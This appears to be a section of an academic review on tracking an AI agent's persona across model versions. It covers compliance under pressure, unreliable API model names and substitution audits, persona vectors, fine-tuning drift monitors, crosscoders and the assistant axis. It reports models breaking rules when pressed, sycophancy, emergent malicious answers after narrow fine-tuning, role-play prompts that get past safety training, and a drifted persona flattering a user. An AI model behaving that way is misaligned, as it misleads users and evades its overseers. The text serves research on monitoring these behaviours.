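Compliance is a reasonable measure for this agent because its persona puts the rules first. If the agent abandoned them under pressure, it would lose something central to its description. The pressure also makes this a stricter test than an interview, because the agent has to keep to its claim when somebody wants it to do otherwise. Whetten's proposal that genuine identity claims bind an organization rests on a similar idea.

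However, any operator in a regulated field wants a compliant agent, so compliance doesn't distinguish this agent from others. It also covers only part of the persona. A new model could refuse every improper request but stop giving reasons and documenting its decisions. Its compliance score would stay the same, while staff who worked with it might say it had become a different assistant. Scoring each of the four principles separately would detect this, and free-form answers would work better than multiple choice.

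An agent can also violate a rule because it misunderstood it, rather than because it gave in to pressure. If the pharmacy agent picks the wrong option before anyone challenges it and keeps to it afterwards, it may not have understood the rule. If it first picks the right option and then abandons it, the pressure probably changed its decision. Kang and colleagues scored the choices before and after the challenge, but their main results use only the later ones. The number of agents that switched would reflect character more and reading comprehension less.

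Two models can have the same compliance rate without behaving alike. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of its runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. Their decisions would differ in less than 1% of cases if they failed on the same items, but in almost 12% if they failed on entirely different ones. An operator whose old agent was reliable with medicines and careless with invoices would notice if the new one was the reverse. The mismatch that Chen and colleagues measured would show this difference if the researcher subtracts the mismatch between baseline and reload.

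### Which model answered

All these comparisons depend on the researcher knowing which model produced each answer. Each request to a provider's API includes the model's name, but that name may not always refer to the same weights.

Xi's study tested a way of letting an agent's persona change while keeping a reliable record of its actions. Some of its runs used a model called `deepseek-v4-flash`. DeepSeek (2026) says it retired V4-Flash on 10 September 2026 and temporarily routed requests for it to V4.1-Flash, so anyone who repeated the runs under the same name after that date would have tested different weights. Xi concludes that recording a model's name doesn't establish what produced an answer.

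DeepSeek had changed the meaning of a name before. The table combines dates from DeepSeek's notices and change log with IT之家's report of the October update, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布*.

| Name in the request | From | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| `deepseek-chat` | 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| `deepseek-chat` | 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |
| `deepseek-v4-flash` | 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |
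| `deepseek-v4-flash` | 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash |
| `deepseek-flash` | 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash |
| `deepseek-flash` | 17 October 2026 | V4.1-Flash-1017 |

The table leaves out a smaller change. DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash with a release that had the same structure and size but new post-training, which could matter a great deal to someone studying the model's character.

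The October update also produced a new model version. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the two releases differ only in their weights. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, the score rose from 31.2 to 42.3. Kang and colleagues name their model as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but don't give a release date. If they called it through DeepSeek's API, and ran the baseline before 17 October and the reload after it, they compared two versions. The difference of only 0.2 points does not suggest this happened, but a recorded date would settle the question.

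An unreliable model name can lead researchers to treat one version as two, or two versions as one. Suppose a researcher tried to compare V4-Flash with its successor on 20 September by sending the same questions to `deepseek-v4-flash` and `deepseek-flash`. V4.1-Flash would have answered both times, and the researcher might have reported that the replacement changed nothing. Another researcher might have tested `deepseek-v4-flash` on 5 September and again on 15 September to estimate retest variation. That estimate would have included the difference between two versions, and the researcher could then have mistaken a real change for noise.

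Public announcements don't always show which model answered a request. DeepSeek's September notice also said that requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` would go to V4.1-Flash from 14 September, but Xi reports that the company reversed this plan. Someone who trusted the notice could have attributed V4-Pro's answers to V4.1-Flash. Saving the identifier that the API returns with each answer helps show which model produced it. Where Xi did this, the identifier differed from the name in the request.

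Another risk is that companies reselling access to other developers' models may secretly use a cheaper one to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes substitution, in which the cheaper model answers every request, from dilution, in which it answers only some. Dilution can resemble a slight change of character. If a model that complies in 97% of cases answers 80% of the requests and one that complies in 91% answers the rest, the average compliance rate is 95.8%, even though neither model has changed.

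Researchers have begun to develop tests that detect model substitution using only the text of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an honest provider may run the right model somewhat differently from the auditor, for instance on other hardware, and that a careless auditor would mistake the difference for substitution. The auditor therefore needs to know how much one model's answers vary between legitimate setups, which is another form of retest variation.

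*KBF* (2026) describes a test that asks questions at the edge of what the advertised model knows. It detected 227 of 240 substitutions, including all 155 in which the replacement wasn't more expensive than the advertised model. It missed 13 more expensive replacements, because a stronger model can reproduce many of the weaker one's correct answers. This hardly matters for catching fraud, but it is a serious weakness for studying succession, where the new model is usually stronger. An auditor could reduce the problem by adding questions that the old model reliably gets wrong.

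If the weights are open, a researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by downloading both versions and running them on the same machine. Otherwise, each record should contain the name requested, the identifier returned, the date and the settings. Xi also recommends recording the version of the persona file, since an operator may edit it between tests.

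## Measurements inside the model: persona vectors

If a model's weights are open, a researcher can also measure what happens inside the model while it answers. Researchers who study organizations have no close equivalent. Private e-mails and laddering interviews may reflect members' beliefs better than an annual report does, but they still contain only what people chose to say.

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers that each adjust it. These numbers, called activations, change with every text, even though the model's weights stay the same after training. A researcher can treat a list of 4,000 numbers as a point in 4,000-dimensional space and check whether the points for flattering answers lie in a particular direction from the points for frank ones.

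In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey showed how to find such directions for personality traits. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues studied two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their main traits were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), but they also found directions for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

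### From answers to a direction

The researcher writes some instructions that tell the model to show a trait and others that tell it to suppress the trait, then asks the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, follow the original procedure and combine 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Another model rates each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. They then average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract:

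v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

Here h̄⁺ is the average activation for answers that show the trait, h̄⁻ is the average for answers that don't, and v is the persona vector. To find how far another activation a lies in this direction, the researcher projects it onto v:

s = (a · v) / |v|.

The product a · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in a and v, and |v| is the length of v. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) leaves out the division by |v|, which only changes the units.

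Suppose a model has just two activations. They average (6, 5) over its sycophantic answers and (3, 1) over its frank ones, so the difference v is (3, 4), with length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The researcher then asks the original model and two fine-tuned versions some neutral questions.

| Answers | Average activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, on instruction | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Frank, on instruction | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
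| Original model | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| Version A | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Version B | (8, −1) | 4.0 |

Version A's projection is (5×3 + 5×4) / 5 = 7, so it has moved most of the way towards the sycophantic answers. Version B's activations have changed more than A's, but at a right angle to the vector, so its projection is the same as the original model's. B may have become terser or more pious, but the researcher would need another vector to find out.

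### Following a model through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can change the model's character in unexpected ways. For instance, models fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Beckmann and Butlin report that persona vectors predicted the personality changes that this kind of narrow fine-tuning produced. They also report that the vectors tended to shift together, so a rise along one may partly reflect a change in another trait.

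*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a routine check of this kind. The researchers extract seven trait directions from the model before fine-tuning. At each stage of training, they give the model 115 neutral prompts, average its activations just before it begins to answer, and project the average onto each direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that this monitor almost perfectly distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning on three kinds of data its designers had not used to build it.

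However, the monitor detected significant drift at about the same point in training that the model's answers became measurably misaligned, so it gave little advance warning. A method called CANARY may do better. The CANARY paper claims that the method detects harmful training data from changes inside the model, and that harmful data leaves no visible trace in the model's writing when it makes up less than 7.5% of the training data. If both claims hold, internal measures can reveal changes that behavioral tests miss.

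Most of these experiments involve drastic changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on examples of a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. A developer who wants a successor to keep its predecessor's character would presumably cause much smaller changes, which a measure that detects an almost entirely sycophantic model might still miss. To estimate retest variation, a researcher could fine-tune the same model several times on harmless data and see how much the projections change.

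Using the original model's vectors on a fine-tuned descendant is reasonable because the descendant starts from the same weights and mostly keeps the same internal coordinates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of initial training, and vectors from early in training still influenced the finished model in the expected direction.

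The directions did turn during initial training, though. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end, an angle of more than 70 degrees. Most of the turning happened early, so a short fine-tuning probably leaves a vector roughly right. Extracting the vector again from the descendant is still worthwhile, because if it has turned a long way, equal projections may no longer mean the same thing, much as equal survey scores may not after gamma change.

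### Correlates, causes and missing traits

The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets of answers. If a model's sycophantic answers are also longer, the vector will partly point towards length, and a new version that only writes longer answers will seem more sycophantic.

To test whether a direction affects the trait, researchers steer the model, which means adding the vector to its activations while it writes. Sun and Zhang did this with a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. In a game where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. This is good evidence that the direction influences the model's behavior and isn't just correlated with it.

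Their vector for forgiveness worked less well. In a game about trusting someone who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering made the model's answers sound more forgiving to the model judging them, but the choices in those answers became less forgiving. The answers mentioned rebuilding confidence but recommended sending small, cautious sums. Researchers usually select the answers for a persona vector by how they read, so the vector may capture how a model talks about a trait better than how it acts on it. A researcher who uses a projection to measure conduct should check it against choices like these.

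A low projection can also be ambiguous. Sun and Zhang found that prompts encouraging altruism raised the projection, but answers after selfish prompts looked much like answers after no prompt. They suggest that the model may already be selfish by default, or that selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism. If the directions are different, a new version could become more selfish without scoring lower on altruism.

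Like questionnaires, persona vectors cover only the traits that researchers think to look for. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, drew up a list of 53 traits, which they describe as the broadest so far, but even that list could omit the trait that changes. Extraction can also fail for traits that are on the list. The open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers when instructed to, so the researchers had nothing to subtract from. They instead extracted the vector from a fine-tuned variant and applied it to the original model, where it worked. If they had stopped at the refusal, they might have concluded that the model had no such direction.

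### A successor with other coordinates

The original model's vectors are of little use for a successor that the developer trains from scratch. Because training starts from random numbers, the two models may store sycophancy in different directions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the successor behaves exactly like the original model but stores everything at a right angle to it, so that (4, 2) becomes (−2, 4). Its projection onto the old vector is (−2×3 + 4×4) / 5 = 2, which is half the original model's and below the average for frank answers. The researcher would report a large fall in sycophancy when only the coordinates had changed. If the successor's lists of numbers are longer than the original's, the researcher can't calculate the projection.

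Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by extracting new vectors from each model and comparing how each model responds to steering. They call a trait natural if the model already shows it strongly, steerable if it appears only when they add the vector, and intractable if their procedure can't bring it out. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and three were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, excluding evil, seven were steerable, seven natural and four intractable. A researcher could compare successive versions of a model in the same way. But these categories depend on another model's ratings of the answers, so they measure the model's behaviour as much as its internal state.

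*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares the internal features of separately trained models. Both models process the same text, and a program called a crosscoder learns to reconstruct each model's activations as a sum of a small number of features. Each shared feature has a direction in the first model and a corresponding direction in the second. The method also reserves some features for each model alone, because ordinary crosscoders tend to find shared features and miss those found in only one model.

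The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model. In Qwen, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. With this feature turned up, it produced propaganda, and with the feature turned down, it gave a more truthful answer. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. They had expected political differences like these, but were surprised to find a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning it up made the model cite copyright as a reason to refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

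The copyright feature is the most encouraging result for detecting change, because nobody had to specify the difference in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the crosscoder to translate a persona vector between models. They expressed Llama's sycophancy vector in terms of shared features, rebuilt it from Qwen's versions of those features, and used the result to make Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This shows that the two directions correspond, but a projection of 4 may not mean the same amount of sycophancy in both models.

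The method makes many errors. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features it assigned to one model reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation with known differences, their version found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but usually raised more false alarms. The results also varied with the random starting point of the crosscoder's training. Across three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice, so failing to find a difference in one run is weak evidence that there is none.

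They recommend using the method to find candidates for further tests, which seems right. Running it on two models that differ only in their random starting points would show how many "exclusive" features arise by chance. The method also had trouble in preliminary comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned descendant, the kind of comparison for which persona vectors are most useful.

### The assistant axis

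Persona vectors measure one trait at a time. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a measure of how close a model is to its default persona, the helpful assistant that developers try to create in post-training. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer up to 1,200 prompts in each. They averaged the activations for each role, and then calculated

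assistant axis = average when the model answers as itself − average over all the roles.

A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving like its usual self, and a low projection means it has taken on some other character.

Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the roles differed most in each model, which was similar to the assistant axis. They could not compare these directions between models, so they compared the positions of the 275 roles along them. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models, with roles like evaluator and reviewer at one end and roles like bard and ghost at the other. The same comparison would work for a model and a separately trained successor. For example, if "therapist" had moved far relative to the other roles, how the successor represents an assistant might have changed.

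The axis can also show a model's persona changing during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their default persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message.

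To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers prevented the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a set level along it. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used role-play to get round the models' safety training, without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. Position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), partly because it doesn't show which character has replaced the assistant. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more willing to help with harmful requests.

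The axis is poorly suited to detecting a change in the default persona. If a researcher recalculates it for a successor model, the successor's ordinary answers will lie towards the assistant end by construction, even if the new assistant is curt and the old one was warm. Comparing which traits lie closest to each version's default would be more informative. Lu and colleagues found that these included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen, and "strategic" and "patient" for Llama.

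None of the three was a frontier model or used extended reasoning in the experiments. Lu and colleagues doubt that a single straight line can fully represent the assistant. Outsiders can't repeat the work on most leading commercial models because the developers don't release the weights.

### One mind or two

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a user kept pressing Qwen about its consciousness. The model moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Beckmann and Butlin ask whether such a shift changes one mind's character or replaces that mind with another. They think the question is worth asking even if one regards talk of minds in language models as a useful fiction.

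On what they call the virtual instance view, the individual is the model as it runs in a single conversation, so Qwen's shift was a change of character. They compare it to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his head. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but most people would say the same man survived with a different character. On the instance-persona view, by contrast, a mind lasts only as long as one persona is active, so Qwen's conversation contained two minds in succession.

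The best argument for a single mind is that the later persona can draw on internal states from earlier in the conversation, much as Gage kept his memories. Beckmann and Butlin tested this by taking a conversation in which Qwen had already drifted and editing the stored activations from its earlier answers to make them more assistant-like. When they asked Qwen who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a "language model" all ten times after it. Its current persona therefore depended at least partly on those stored activations.

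The case for two minds relies on coherence. The assistant and the persona that replaced it have incompatible values, and an observer can predict their behavior more easily by treating them as separate characters than as one mind that contradicts itself. Gage's continuous body is also a large part of why people think he survived, and a program that may run on several computers during one conversation has no comparable body.

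Beckmann and Butlin also consider a model-persona view, on which every conversation that brings out the same persona in a model involves the same mind. This view requires personas to occupy distinct regions of activation space, with natural boundaries between them. They think the evidence for such regions is partial. Internal measurements could improve it, for instance by showing whether models jump between a few stable positions or move gradually between them. But these measurements would not settle whether crossing a boundary ends an individual.

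The answer may also depend on what one counts as the persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studied an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A software fault left Paul's description out of the system prompt whenever a conversation resumed. In one experiment with this fault, ten agents went on chatting normally after an automated check-in, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when someone asked. Paul would count as still present if the persona is the agents' manner, but not if it is whom they mean by "I".

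Beckmann and Butlin argue that a new mind begins when a different model takes over in the middle of a conversation. The new model can't use the old one's stored activations and has to build its own by rereading the transcript. A successor would therefore be a new individual even if it matched the old model on every trait. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to say that one individual continues through the whole conversation, whichever models produce it, which means that individual could continue even if every trait had changed.
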